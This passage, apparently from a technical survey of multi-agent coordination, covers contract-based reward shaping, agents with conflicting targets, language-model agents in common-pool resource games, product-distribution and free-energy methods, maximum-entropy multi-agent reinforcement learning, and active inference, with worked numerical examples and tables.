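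In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, agents trained with MOCA matched or beat a single controller that chose everyone's actions to maximise total reward. Where the controller did worse, it was because it had to search a much larger set of joint actions and did not find the best ones. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there was so much space that selfish agents did best. In the larger public goods games, the controller did better than MOCA.

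These results assume perfect enforcement. The software changed the agents' rewards automatically, so no agent could break a contract. Outside a simulation, someone would have to observe the harmful actions and collect the payments. The researchers also designed the possible contracts by hand, which required knowing in advance which actions caused the harm.

### Two agents that revise each other's work

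Sometimes agents' goals conflict so directly that no outcome is better for both. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, analysed two agents that take turns revising a list of numbers. Agent W moves the latest version towards its target w\*, and then agent U moves the result towards its own target u\*:

wₜ₊₁ = uₜ − ηS_W(uₜ − w\*)

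uₜ₊₁ = wₜ₊₁ − ηS_U(wₜ₊₁ − u\*)

Here wₜ and uₜ are the versions that W and U produce in round t, and η is the step size. The matrices S_W and S_U determine how strongly each agent corrects errors in each direction, and they depend on the examples in that agent's prompt.

If the list has only one number, S_W and S_U are numbers too. With small steps, the agents settle close to

(S_W w\* + S_U u\*) / (S_W + S_U).

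Suppose W's target is 0 and U's is 10, with S_W = 1 and S_U = 3. The agents settle near 7.5, about 7.5 from W's target and 2.5 from U's. Their behaviour minimises the squared distance from 0 plus three times the squared distance from 10, although nobody chose that objective. A designer who cared equally about both squared distances would want 5.

Cosentino and colleagues state that both agents end up equally far from their targets if each corrects errors equally in every direction. As the example shows, this holds only if the two agents also correct errors with equal strength.

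With larger steps, one agent can reach its target while the other does not. Suppose U removes its whole error in one turn (ηS_U = 1), while W removes half of its error. U sets the number to 10, W moves it to 5, and U moves it back to 10. When each agent is measured after its own turn, U is always exactly on target and W is off by 5. For a longer list, U must fully correct its error only in the direction W pushes. If W could also remove its whole error in one turn, the number would alternate between 0 and 10, and each agent would reach its target on its own turn.

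Small transformer networks trained to make such updates behaved as the theory predicts. GPT-5-mini also reproduced the one-sided result over 100 runs, but its instructions included the formula for each step, so the runs support the mathematics but do not show how language models with conflicting goals would edit a real document. The analysis also covers a more cooperative arrangement, in which U chooses a new target each turn to correct W's remaining error. W then reaches its own target faster than it would alone.

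### Language models that share a resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource for 12 months. In one scenario, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons.

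From a full lake, the agents can safely take 10 tons each. If one agent takes an extra ton, 49 tons remain and grow to 98. To refill the lake, the group must catch 2 tons less than usual the next month, or 0.4 tons less per agent. Over the two months, the greedy agent gains 0.6 tons and the group loses 1 ton.

Across 15 runs per model, GPT-4o groups kept the resource going for the full year in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus groups in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo groups in 40%. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never did. These models are several generations old, but the experiment also tested conditions that matter for newer ones. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs in which the resource lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

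Agents also did significantly better when told to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording of this instruction, which includes the largest amount each agent can take without shrinking the stock. The improvement may therefore come partly from knowing that amount, not only from moral reasoning.

In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of people and groups of language models harvested apples that grew back more slowly as they became scarce. The people usually left enough apples for the supply to recover, whether or not they could communicate, while the language models used up all the apples within 250 steps. People also sustained the supply under almost all conditions in a harder version with slower regrowth and 1,000 steps.

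*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared groups of agents with altruistic instructions, selfish instructions or an even mixture, in environments where a resource grew back slowly or quickly. The choice of model mattered as well as the instructions, and groups that used DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, lasted significantly longer than groups that used any other model tested. In the paper's simulations of punishment, harsher penalties generally helped the resource last longer when it grew back at a moderate rate.

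*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites public goods experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and others in which capable models failed to coordinate even though they would have lost nothing by doing so. A model that reasons well about its own payoff in a social dilemma may conclude that it should defect.

Assistants acting for different users may never communicate with one another. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, note that web crawlers collecting training data for language models have already knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. To study such situations, they asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games and then turn them into programs. In half of the instructions they asked for a collective attitude, and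 in the other half a selfish one. The programs played 20 rounds in groups of up to 256, without communicating or knowing which agents had cooperated.

In the public goods game, each agent either keeps 1 unit or contributes it, and the group doubles the contributions and divides them equally. A contributor gets back 0.5 from its own contribution in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. In the commons game, each agent takes either half or all of its equal share of the stock. A full stock recovers completely if all agents take half, but never recovers if they all take their full shares.

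The researchers classify the third game as a social dilemma, but it is partly a problem of coordinating which agents contribute. Every agent receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes, and agents that do not contribute keep 1. The total is highest when exactly half contribute. A contributor that then stopped would gain 1 but lose 2, so no agent gains by deviating from this outcome.

Total reward differed substantially between models when programs from the same model played together. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of a user who had earned more. In larger groups, selfish programs took over and total reward was low. One likely reason is that large groups are less likely to contain mostly contributors by chance. Free-riders earn more than contributors within any public goods group, but contributors in a small group made up mostly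 of contributors may earn more than free-riders in other groups. The simulation doesn't show how quickly real users would reach the same outcome through imitation.

Changing the rules can help here too. Hao and colleagues describe MAC-SPGG, a public goods game in which language models contribute one after another. With suitably chosen rewards, contributing is the best choice for every agent at every turn, so universal cooperation is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Like the other remedies, this requires someone with the power to set the rewards.

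## Free energy as an objective for many independent decision-makers

In the climbing game, agents with a common reward get stuck because each one settles early on the action that looks best against its partner's current behaviour. One remedy is to keep every agent's behaviour partly random and to reward that randomness in the group's objective. David Wolpert, who had developed difference rewards with Kagan Tumer, turned this idea into a general method in the early 2000s. He called it product-distribution theory, and later probability collectives.

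### The objective

Each agent i keeps a probability distribution qᵢ over its own actions and acts by drawing from it, independently of the others. The probability of a joint action x is the product

q(x) = q₁(x₁) × … × qₙ(xₙ),

which gives the theory its name. Together the agents minimise

L(q) = β × (expected cost) − H(q),

where H is entropy and cost is minus G. (Wolpert's papers write G for the cost itself.) L is β times the free energy defined at the start, so both have the same minimum. Because the agents act independently, H(q) is the sum of their separate entropies.

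In *Distributed Control by Lagrangian Steepest Descent*, Wolpert, Bieniawski and Bandari justify the entropy term by supposing that a designer knows only what expected cost to aim for. Among distributions with that expected cost, the one with the highest entropy is the easiest to find by random search. Once the agents have found it, the designer sets a lower target and they search again. Each lower target corresponds to a larger β, so in practice the designer raises β in stages. Randomness is therefore only a way to search for a low cost.

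To find the minimum for one agent, hold the others' distributions fixed. Let cᵢ(xᵢ) be the expected cost if agent i takes action xᵢ, averaged over what the others might do. Agent i then faces the single-agent problem solved earlier, with cᵢ as the cost, and the solution is

qᵢ(xᵢ) = e^(−β cᵢ(xᵢ)) / Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is a Boltzmann distribution for each agent. The equations are coupled, because cᵢ depends on all the other agents' distributions. Wolpert and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the tool John Nash used for his equilibria, to show that a solution exists for every β. In a solution, every action keeps some probability. As β grows, each agent concentrates on its cheapest actions, and the solution approaches a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call such a solution a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that Richard McKelvey and Thomas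 Palfrey introduced in 1995.

### Distance from the ideal joint distribution

A central controller that could choose any joint distribution, including one in which the agents' actions depend on each other, would minimise L with

p(x) = e^(−β cost(x)) / Z.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the agents' distribution q is from this ideal:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)].

It is zero if q and p are identical and positive otherwise. It is not an ordinary distance, because D(q‖p) and D(p‖q) usually differ. Since ln p(x) = −β cost(x) − ln Z,

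D(q‖p) = β × (expected cost) − H(q) + ln Z = L(q) + ln Z.

The last term does not depend on q, so agents that minimise L are looking for the independent behaviour closest to that of an ideal controller. Physicists call the result a mean-field approximation.

### The matching game

Suppose agents A and B each choose action 1 or 2, and the cost is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Let a and b be their probabilities of choosing action 1. A's expected cost is 1 − b for action 1 and b for action 2, so A's Boltzmann equation is

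ln [a/(1 − a)] = β(2b − 1).

B's equation is the same with a and b swapped. Each agent's probability rises with the other's, so a and b must be equal in any solution.

The equations have a solution at every β in which each agent chooses between the two actions with equal probability, a = b = 1/2. To look for other solutions, increase both probabilities from 1/2 by a small amount d. The left side rises by about 4d and the right side by 2βd. If β is at most 2, the left side remains larger as d grows, so there is no other solution. If β is above 2, the right side is larger at first, but the left side goes to infinity as a approaches 1, so the two sides must be equal at some point in between. This gives a solution in which both agents favour action 1 and, by symmetry, another in which both favour action 2. The table compares the possibilities at β = 3.

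| Behaviour | Probability of matching | Entropy | L | Divergence from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent tosses a coin | 50% | 1.39 | 0.114 | 0.855 |
| Both favour the same action, with probability 0.93 | 87% | 0.51 | −0.117 | 0.625 |
| Ideal joint distribution | 95% | 0.88 | −0.742 | 0 |

The ideal distribution puts about 48% on each of the two matching pairs. A controller could produce it by tossing one coin for both agents and then making them match nearly every time. Independent agents have no shared coin, so to match often they must both favor the same action, which lowers their entropy. Each still randomizes separately, so they mismatch more often than under the ideal distribution. This gap shrinks as β grows and the agents commit more fully to one action, since two agents that always take action 1 match without a shared coin. At β = 5 they match 98.6% of the time, compared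 with 99.3% under the ideal distribution.

The game also shows why L can have several minima. If only one agent's distribution varies, L has a single minimum, because expected cost is then linear and minus entropy curves upwards. If both vary, expected cost contains the product of a and b, so L may have more than one minimum. Above β = 2, the pair of coin tosses is a saddle point, where L falls if both agents lean towards the same action and rises if they lean in opposite directions.

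The two minima of the matching game are equally good, but in other games one is worse. Macready and Wolpert (2018), in *Distributed Constrained Optimization with Semicoordinate Transformations*, give an example with these costs:

| | Agent 2: action 0 | Agent 2: action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Agent 1: action 1 | 25 | 2 |

At β = 1/7, L is lowest when the agents choose action 0 with probabilities 0.95 and 0.91, which gives an expected cost of about 2.6. L has another minimum at 0.14 and 0.08, where the expected cost is about 5.6. Agents that start near this worse minimum and only take steps that lower L stay there.

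The reverse divergence, D(p‖q), has only one minimum, where each agent takes each action as often as it does under the ideal distribution. But in the matching game, the ideal distribution has each agent take each action half the time. Agents that independently copied those frequencies would match only half the time, no matter how large β was.

Macready and Wolpert suggest changing what the agents choose. In the matching game, A could pick an action and B could pick "same" or "opposite". If A tosses a fair coin and B picks "same" with probability 0.95, two independent choices reproduce the ideal distribution. Working out B's action then requires knowing both choices, which is easy inside an optimisation program but requires a message between two robots. A more general version makes several copies of the team and adds a supervisor agent that picks which copy acts, so each copy can settle on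 a different solution.

### How agents find a minimum

The basic algorithm uses only each agent's own distribution and the cost that the whole group incurs:

1. Every agent starts with equal probabilities for all its actions, and β starts low.
2. The agents draw a block of joint actions, and every agent learns the cost of each one.
3. For each of its actions j, agent i averages the costs of the draws in which it took j. This estimates cᵢ(j).
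4. Agent i computes uᵢ(j) = β cᵢ(j) + ln qᵢ(j), which is the slope of L with respect to qᵢ(j), apart from a constant. It subtracts the average of uᵢ over its actions and lowers qᵢ(j) in proportion to the result.
5. The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 until L stops falling. The designer then raises β.

Simulated annealing also searches at gradually falling temperatures, but it changes one trial solution at random. Here the agents adjust the probabilities of their actions, so they can use gradient methods even if the actions are categories such as "left" and "right".

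If all the agents jump straight to the Boltzmann distributions for their current costs at the same time, they can oscillate instead of settling. Suppose two agents need to choose the same action, and at β = 3 agent A favours action 1 with probability 0.93 while agent B favours action 2 just as strongly. A's best response is to favour action 2 and B's is to favour action 1, so a simultaneous jump swaps their preferences. They still mismatch 87% of the time, and the next jump swaps them back. Macready and Wolpert call this thrashing. The agents can avoid it by taking turns, moving only part of the way, or averaging their cost estimates over several rounds.

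In larger groups, each agent also needs more samples to estimate how its choice affects G. In the earlier example of 101 agents that each choose 0 or 1, an agent's choice changes G by 1, while the others' choices add noise with a standard deviation of 5. The agent needs about 10,000 samples to estimate that change with a standard error of 0.1. With 10,001 agents, it needs about a million.

Difference rewards fix this problem, and they leave agent i's Boltzmann distribution unchanged because they shift all of its expected costs by the same amount. Macready and Wolpert also derive that subtracting the average cost over all the actions agent i could have taken, with each action weighted by one over the number of times it appeared in the block, removes the most noise from a gradient step.

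For example, suppose an agent took action 1 in 90 draws and action 2 in 10. The weights are then 0.1 for action 1 and 0.9 for action 2. After the subtraction, each draw of action 1 contains 0.9 of the cost difference between the two actions, and each draw of action 2 contains only 0.1. Action 2, whose average is based on only ten draws, is therefore left with less noise. This is the aristocrat reward with specific weights. The wonderful life reward, with the agent's least likely action as the default, approximates it with less computation.

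### Tests of product-distribution methods

Macready and Wolpert tested the theory on satisfiability problems, in which a solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause named three variables and failed only if all three had the wrong value. A separate agent controlled each variable. The probability that a clause fails is the product of its three agents' probabilities of choosing the wrong value, so the program could calculate every expected cost exactly, without drawing samples. The program also gave each clause a weight and raised it whenever the clause was still likely to fail. Raising the weights had the same effect as raising β.

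On a problem with 100 variables and 430 clauses, agents that toss coins break about 54 clauses on average, while the trained agents satisfied all 430. On a problem with 250 variables and 1,015 clauses, three of four copies of the team had found different complete solutions after 8,000 steps, and the fourth broke one clause. In a minimisation problem with 300 variables, five copies found five different settings with low objective values, and even the two most similar differed in 12 variables.

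These runs show that the method can find several solutions at once, but the researchers did not compare it with other solvers, and they call the examples illustrative. The runs used no samples, so they also did not test the repair for noisy samples. Macready and Wolpert recommend the method for problems about which little is known, and specialised algorithms for familiar ones.

In *Adaptive, Distributed Control of Constrained Multi-Agent Systems*, Bieniawski and Wolpert (2004) compared a product-distribution method with a group of agents that each ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The product-distribution method, which was based on Newton's method and so used the curvature of L as well as its slope, did better in all three sets of experiments.

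### Agents with different costs

If each agent has its own cost, agent i minimises its own free energy, β × (its expected cost) − H(qᵢ), and its Boltzmann equation uses that cost. In general, there is then no single function that all the agents minimise.

Suppose agent B in the matching game wants to mismatch while A still wants to match. One of them can then always gain by switching, so the game has no potential, like the heads-or-tails example earlier. Adding entropy doesn't give it one, because each agent's entropy depends only on its own distribution. For every β, the only solution to the equations is for both agents to choose each action with probability 1/2. Taking turns no longer prevents thrashing. At β = 3, agents that take turns jumping to their Boltzmann distributions keep cycling, each favouring one action with probability 0.93 and then the other.

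If the game has an exact potential, the agents minimise a common free energy, as in the housing model, whose energy term is minus the potential. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always raises an agent's payoff by 1, each agent defects with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)).

| β | Probability that each agent defects | Expected total reward (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 4.54 |
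| 3 | 0.95 | 4.09 |

Raising β makes each agent better at pursuing its own reward and lowers G.

### Entropy in multi-agent reinforcement learning

The agents described so far make one choice each. In *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) extend the approach to teams that act over many steps for a common reward. They derive the objective by variational inference, which approximates a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one.

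The derivation treats success as if it were evidence. Give each step a label that says whether it was optimal, and let the probability of "optimal" be proportional to e^(r/α), where r is the reward at that step and α is a temperature, equal to 1/β. Now suppose every step was optimal, and ask which sequences of states and actions are likely. The answer is a distribution that favours sequences with high total reward. The agents approximate it with policies that choose independently in each state, while the environment keeps its real transition probabilities. Without that last restriction, the agents would plan as though luck were on their side. Minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the approximation to the target is then the same as maximising

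J = expected sum over steps of [r + α Σ H(πᵢ)],

where πᵢ is agent i's policy and the inner sum runs over the agents. This is the free energy with its sign reversed, added up over time.

The resulting algorithm is called heterogeneous-agent soft actor-critic (HASAC). A central network estimates the value of each joint action, including future rewards and future entropy. The agents then update their policies one at a time in random order, and each accounts for the updates already made, which keeps their changes from conflicting. At the end of training, each agent's probability for an action is proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's estimated value averaged over the other agents' behaviour. These are the coupled Boltzmann equations again, so the agents have reached a quantal response equilibrium.

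Liu and colleagues proved that J never falls from one update to the next and that the policies converge to a quantal response equilibrium. They proved the same for a wider family of algorithms, including ones that limit how far a policy can move in one update. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions and exact calculations, but the practical version uses neural networks.

*Light Aircraft Game* (2025) describes HASAC as a way to avoid poor equilibria, but its theorems do not guarantee this. In the matching game at α = 1/3, two agents that start by choosing each action with probability 1/2 are already at a quantal response equilibrium, so neither gains by changing its policy alone. The coordinated solutions have a higher J, but the agents would find them only if noise moved them away from this equilibrium. The example also contradicts the paper's proposition that one round of updates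 gives the best joint policy for the current value estimates. The guarantee that J never falls does not depend on that proposition, because it requires only that no agent's update lowers J.

In a small experiment by Liu and colleagues, the outcome depended heavily on the temperature. Two agents each chose A, B or C. The reward was 5 if both chose A, 10 if both chose B and 20 if both chose C, and each of these matches was a Nash equilibrium. Both agents initially chose A with probability 0.6. MAPPO and a related method, HAPPO, both settled on A. The next table gives the final behaviour of the HASAC agents.

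| Temperature α | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | Both always choose A |
| 5 | Both always choose C |
| 10 | Both choose C 91% of the time |
| 15 | Both choose C 56% of the time |

Agents with too little randomness never leave the nearest equilibrium, while agents with too much find the best one but often fail to play it. The researchers used fixed temperatures, which control this randomness, for some tasks and let the algorithm tune the temperature for others.

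In larger tests, HASAC did best on 31 of 35 tasks across six benchmarks, including robot hands, simulated football and StarCraft. On a four-legged robot with separate agents controlling its legs, it also beat a version of itself that used deterministic policies with added noise, and its results varied less between runs. The table gives median win rates on StarCraft. FOP is an earlier entropy-based method that assumes the best joint policy can be split into individual policies, one for each agent.

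| Battle | HASAC | MAPPO | QMIX | FOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 90.0% | 75.0% | 77.3% | 46.9% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 12.5% |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 90.0% | 97.5% | 82.8% | 0% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 95.0% | 85.0% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Average of all eight battles | 93.4% | 87.8% | 77.4% | 26.7% |

HASAC had the highest median in four of the eight battles and tied for the highest in another. Its lead over QMIX comes largely from the hydralisk battle, but after Hu, Harding and colleagues retuned QMIX, it won that battle 84% of the time. The comparison with QMIX is therefore weak evidence about the value of entropy. HASAC's lead over MAPPO is more consistent but modest.

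### Agents with limited information processing

Entropy can also represent a real limit on the agents. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) starts from the physics of computation. Suppose a machine stores its uncertainty as a gas particle that could be anywhere in a box. To rule out half the possibilities, it has to compress the gas to half its volume, which takes a fixed amount of work. Narrowing eight equally likely options to one takes three such halvings, or three bits. In general, the information an agent needs to move from a default policy q to a chosen policy P is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖q).

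Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, apply this measure to organisations. All the agents serve one utility U, which depends on the state of the world and the group's final action. Each agent can process only a limited number of bits on average. The group maximises

(expected U) − Σ (1/βₖ) × (average information that agent k processes),

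where the average takes account of how often agent k is called on, and each βₖ is set so that the agent stays within its limit. The optimal default policy for an agent turns out to be its own average behaviour, and specialisation follows from this. An agent that only ever handles eight kinds of request needs at most three bits to pick the right answer, whereas one that handles 24 needs 4.6.

The main example is a call centre with 24 possible calls, divided into three topics with two subcategories each and four calls per subcategory. The right answer is worth 1, another answer from the same subcategory 0.85, one from the topic's other subcategory 0.7, and any other answer 0. The table shows the average value of a random answer when the agent knows only part of what the call is about.

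| What the agent knows | Information | Average value of a random answer that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0.26 |
| Topic | 1.6 bits | 0.79 |
| Subcategory | 2.6 bits | 0.89 |
| Exact call | 4.6 bits | 1.00 |

Most of the value comes from identifying each call's topic correctly. Gottwald and Braun arranged ten agents, none of which could process 4.6 bits alone. If the first agent could process 1.6 bits and the others 0.1 each, a hierarchy worked best. The first agent sorted calls by topic, one of three middle agents passed each call on, and one of six specialists answered it. Two other arrangements did considerably worse. In one, only the first agent heard the customer. In the other, several agents heard the customer, but every answer came from a single agent who had not heard the call.

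The best structure changed with the limits. If the first agent could process only 1 bit, it could no longer tell the three topics apart. If the first agent had that limit and a second could process 0.5 bits, the group did better when both listened to every call and jointly chose among eight specialists. A hierarchy could also be too rigid. In another test, the first agent could process 0.4 bits and the three middle agents 2.6 each. The first agent's mistakes were permanent when each middle agent could reach only two specialists, but the group ignored its sorting when every middle agent could reach all six.

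Gottwald and Braun then compared every arrangement with up to three stages and ten agents on 12 utility functions and 148 sets of limits. The design with two joint selectors and eight specialists performed best most often, though two hierarchies came close. In the six best designs, each later stage or group of specialists had more agents than the stage before it, and every agent could observe the world directly. Most agents in the tests had the same limit, so the ranking favours designs that suit agents of similar ability. The search algorithm can also stop at a local optimum. Information could flow only forwards, so no specialist could send a call back.

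## Active inference: shared beliefs, shared preferences and group-level agents

In Wolpert's theory, free energy scores how a group chooses its actions. Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed as a theory of the brain, also uses a free energy to score what an agent believes. Researchers have since applied it to groups, and their work contains three separate claims:

1. Agents that share a model of the world, or share preferences, will coordinate.
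2. If each agent minimises its own free energy, the group's free energy is minimised too.
3. The group is itself an agent, with a free energy of its own.

These claims need separate evidence, because agents could coordinate without forming a larger agent, and a group could have a free energy that its members fail to minimise.

### How one agent forms beliefs

An active-inference agent has a generative model, which gives the probability p(o, s) of each combination of an observation o and a hidden state of the world s. After each observation, the agent forms a belief q(s), which assigns a probability to every possible state. It looks for the belief with the lowest variational free energy:

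F(q) = Σ q(s) × [−ln p(o, s)] − H(q).

The first term is high if the belief gives high probability to states that fit the observation badly or were unlikely beforehand. The second term is the entropy of the belief, which favours spreading probability over many states.

For example, one rescuer in the two-door problem has a signal that is correct 80% of the time, and it points left. The model assigns a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to this signal and a victim on the left, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to this signal and a victim on the right.

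| Belief that the victim is on the left | First term | Entropy | Variational free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |

The best belief is 0.8, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule. The reason is that the formula can be rewritten as

F(q) = D(q‖p(s|o)) − ln p(o),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's belief and the exact Bayesian answer. The last term, known as surprise, is the same for every belief. In large models the exact answer takes too long to compute, so the agent lowers F to get close to it.

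### How one agent chooses plans

An agent also needs preferences, which active inference writes as a probability distribution p*(o) over observations. The agent treats the outcomes it wants as the ones it expects to see. It then gives each plan an expected free energy:

EFE = Σ q(o) × [−ln p*(o)] − expected information gain.

Here q(o) is the probability of each observation if the agent follows the plan. The first term is the negative of the expected utility, where the utility of an observation is ln p*(o). The information gain is the average divergence between the agent's beliefs after the observation and its beliefs before it.

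Suppose the rescuer has no signal yet and can wait, ask a witness who is always right, or enter the left door. The preferred probabilities are 0.55 for finding the victim, 0.2 for nothing happening, 0.12 for each of the witness's two answers, and 0.01 for an empty room.

| Plan | Expected cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Ask the witness | 2.12 | 0.69 | 1.43 |
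| Enter the left door | 2.60 | 0.69 | 1.91 |

On cost alone, the rescuer would wait, but the information gain makes asking the better plan. In most models, the agent then chooses with some randomness, picking each plan with a probability proportional to e^(−γ × EFE), where γ is a precision that works like β.

### How these differ from cost and entropy

Variational free energy has the same form as the free energy of cost and entropy at β = 1, with −ln p(o, s) as the cost. But its probabilities describe states of the world instead of actions, and its costs come from the agent's model instead of a designer's objective. An agent with low variational free energy understands its observations, but it can still do badly. Suppose two players of the prisoner's dilemma always defect, and each is certain that the other will. Neither is ever surprised, so their variational free energy is zero, even though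 the collective objective G is at its lowest.

Expected free energy includes preferences, but it rewards learning rather than randomness. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its action raises the entropy of its behaviour, but this does not lower its expected free energy unless it learns something from the result. Cost and entropy return only in the final choice between plans, which follows a Boltzmann distribution with expected free energy as the cost.

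### Two agents in a maze

The most direct test of the first claim is a simulation in *Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022). Two agents start on opposite sides of a 21-location maze and succeed if they both press the red button or both press the blue one. Each has a belief about their joint goal, which specifies a button for each agent. When an agent sees its partner move closer to the red button, it becomes more confident that the goal is red.

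In the first experiment, both agents began with equal probabilities for red and blue. Over 100 repetitions, pairs often failed in the first few trials, then settled on one colour and succeeded nearly every time. When the researchers made one agent change its mind, the pair usually needed only one or a few trials to agree again. In another version, agents could not infer anything about the goal from each other's positions. They still learned after each trial whether they had succeeded, but they kept switching colours and failed far more often.

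In the second experiment, only one agent, the leader, knew that the right colour was red. The leader could reach the red button in three moves through the centre of the maze, but on that route the follower could not tell which button the leader was heading for until the last move. A route around the edge took five moves but showed the leader's goal much earlier. Leaders mostly took the long route at first, and from about the tenth trial the short one became more likely. Maisto and colleagues report a similar pattern in people, who tend to take the direct route only when they think their partner is already nearly certain.

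The leader signals because the researchers gave it a belief about the joint goal. It knows its own goal but starts out unsure whether the follower will go to red or blue. Information gain normally measures what an agent learns for itself, and here the leader reduces its own uncertainty by making the follower predictable. Without the information-gain term, leaders signalled less and pairs took longer to succeed.

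Both experiments compare the model only with versions of itself that lack one part, so they show which parts matter but not whether active inference does better than other methods, such as reinforcement learning. The agents also had almost identical models, a short list of possible routes, and direct access to each other's actions. The results support the claim that agents with a shared model and compatible preferences can coordinate, at least in an environment this simple.

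### Sharing beliefs

Agents can also coordinate by telling each other what they believe. If both rescuers get a signal pointing left, each signal gives odds of 4 to 1. When they share their beliefs, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, so both become 94% sure. Friston and colleagues call this kind of sharing federated inference, and have proposed ecosystems of people and machines that pool their knowledge this way. *As One and Many* (2024) describes one of their simulations, in which agents with different views of a scene learned a shared language and used it to track a moving target they wanted to hide from.

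Pooling beliefs works only if agents track where the beliefs came from. Suppose only the first rescuer gets a signal, and the second adopts the first one's belief. If the first then treats the second's belief as new evidence, it becomes 94% sure from a single signal. Sharing beliefs also does not remove a conflict of interest like the one in the prisoner's dilemma.

Federated inference starts from agents that already have a common model of the world. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, ask how agents with private perceptions could come to share words at all. Their answer begins with two agents looking at the same object. Because their perceptions have a common cause, some pairs of perceptions are more likely than they would be if the agents were looking at different things. For perceptions z₁ and z₂, the researchers measure this by

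V = ln [p(z₁, z₂) / (p(z₁) p(z₂))],

and define the pair's collective free energy as the sum of the two agents' variational free energies minus the expected value of V. For the rescuers' signals, V is ln(0.34/0.25) = 0.31 if both point to the same door and ln(0.16/0.25) = −0.45 if they differ. Agreement therefore lowers the collective free energy and disagreement raises it. If objects also fall into categories, the category can account for much of this connection, and a word can stand for the category.

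To agree on words, the agents take turns as speaker and listener. The speaker proposes a word for the object. The listener always accepts if the word fits its own perception at least as well as its current word does. If the word fits less well, the listener accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the two fits, which is one half for a word that fits half as well. The agents never exchange images or the contents of their models.

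In the first experiment, two agents saw different, noisy projections of 256 objects from four categories. Over 16 runs, agents that used this rule recovered the categories better on average, and had a lower collective free energy, than agents that accepted every word or did not communicate. The rule's results did not clearly differ from those of a central program that could use both agents' perceptions. In the second experiment, the agents saw ten scanned objects from different camera angles. The rule again did better than accepting every word, but the central program produced more agreement on words.

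These comparisons are stronger than those in the maze study, though the agents only perceive and name objects and never act on what they learn. The image results also come from the views used in training, so they do not show that the words would carry over to new objects.

### When each agent minimises its own free energy

In the model by Taniguchi and colleagues, the collective free energy includes the agents' agreement, so it is not just the sum of their individual free energies. The second claim is even more doubtful when agents choose actions. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2025) tested it on agents that play games repeatedly. The paper turns payoffs into preferences by making p* proportional to e^payoff, and adds up the agents' expected free energies to score the group.

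The prisoner's dilemma refutes the claim as a general rule. If each agent correctly predicts the other's action with certainty, neither has anything to learn. With payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, each agent's expected free energy is then 4.44 minus its payoff.

| Joint action | A's expected free energy | B's expected free energy | Sum | Total reward (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.44 | 1.44 | 2.88 | 6 |
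| Only A defects | 0.44 | 3.44 | 3.88 | 5 |
| Only B defects | 3.44 | 0.44 | 3.88 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2.44 | 2.44 | 4.88 | 4 |

Each defection lowers the defector's expected free energy but raises the sum across the group, so writing rewards as preferences does not change the dilemma. Without uncertainty, this sum equals a constant minus the total reward, so agents that minimised it would maximise the usual sum of payoffs.

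### Repeated games with changing payoffs

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated Chicken and the stag hunt, not the prisoner's dilemma, and changed the payoffs partway through each run. In Chicken, an agent does best by defecting while the others cooperate, but mutual defection gives everyone the lowest payoff.

Each agent knows its own payoffs but not the others'. After every round it sees what everyone did and updates a separate belief about how likely each player is to cooperate. It multiplies these probabilities to predict the joint action, as in a product distribution, but the product exists only in that agent's model. Earlier active-inference models of games used a single belief about all the players' actions together. With ten players and two actions each, that belief would cover 1,024 combinations, while separate beliefs need only ten probabilities, although the payoff table still needs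 an entry for every combination.

Every 18 to 30 rounds, an agent also revises its model of how players respond to its actions. Its expected free energy therefore includes an extra reward, called novelty, for actions that would change this model. The agent's precision γ varies with the expected free energy of its current options.

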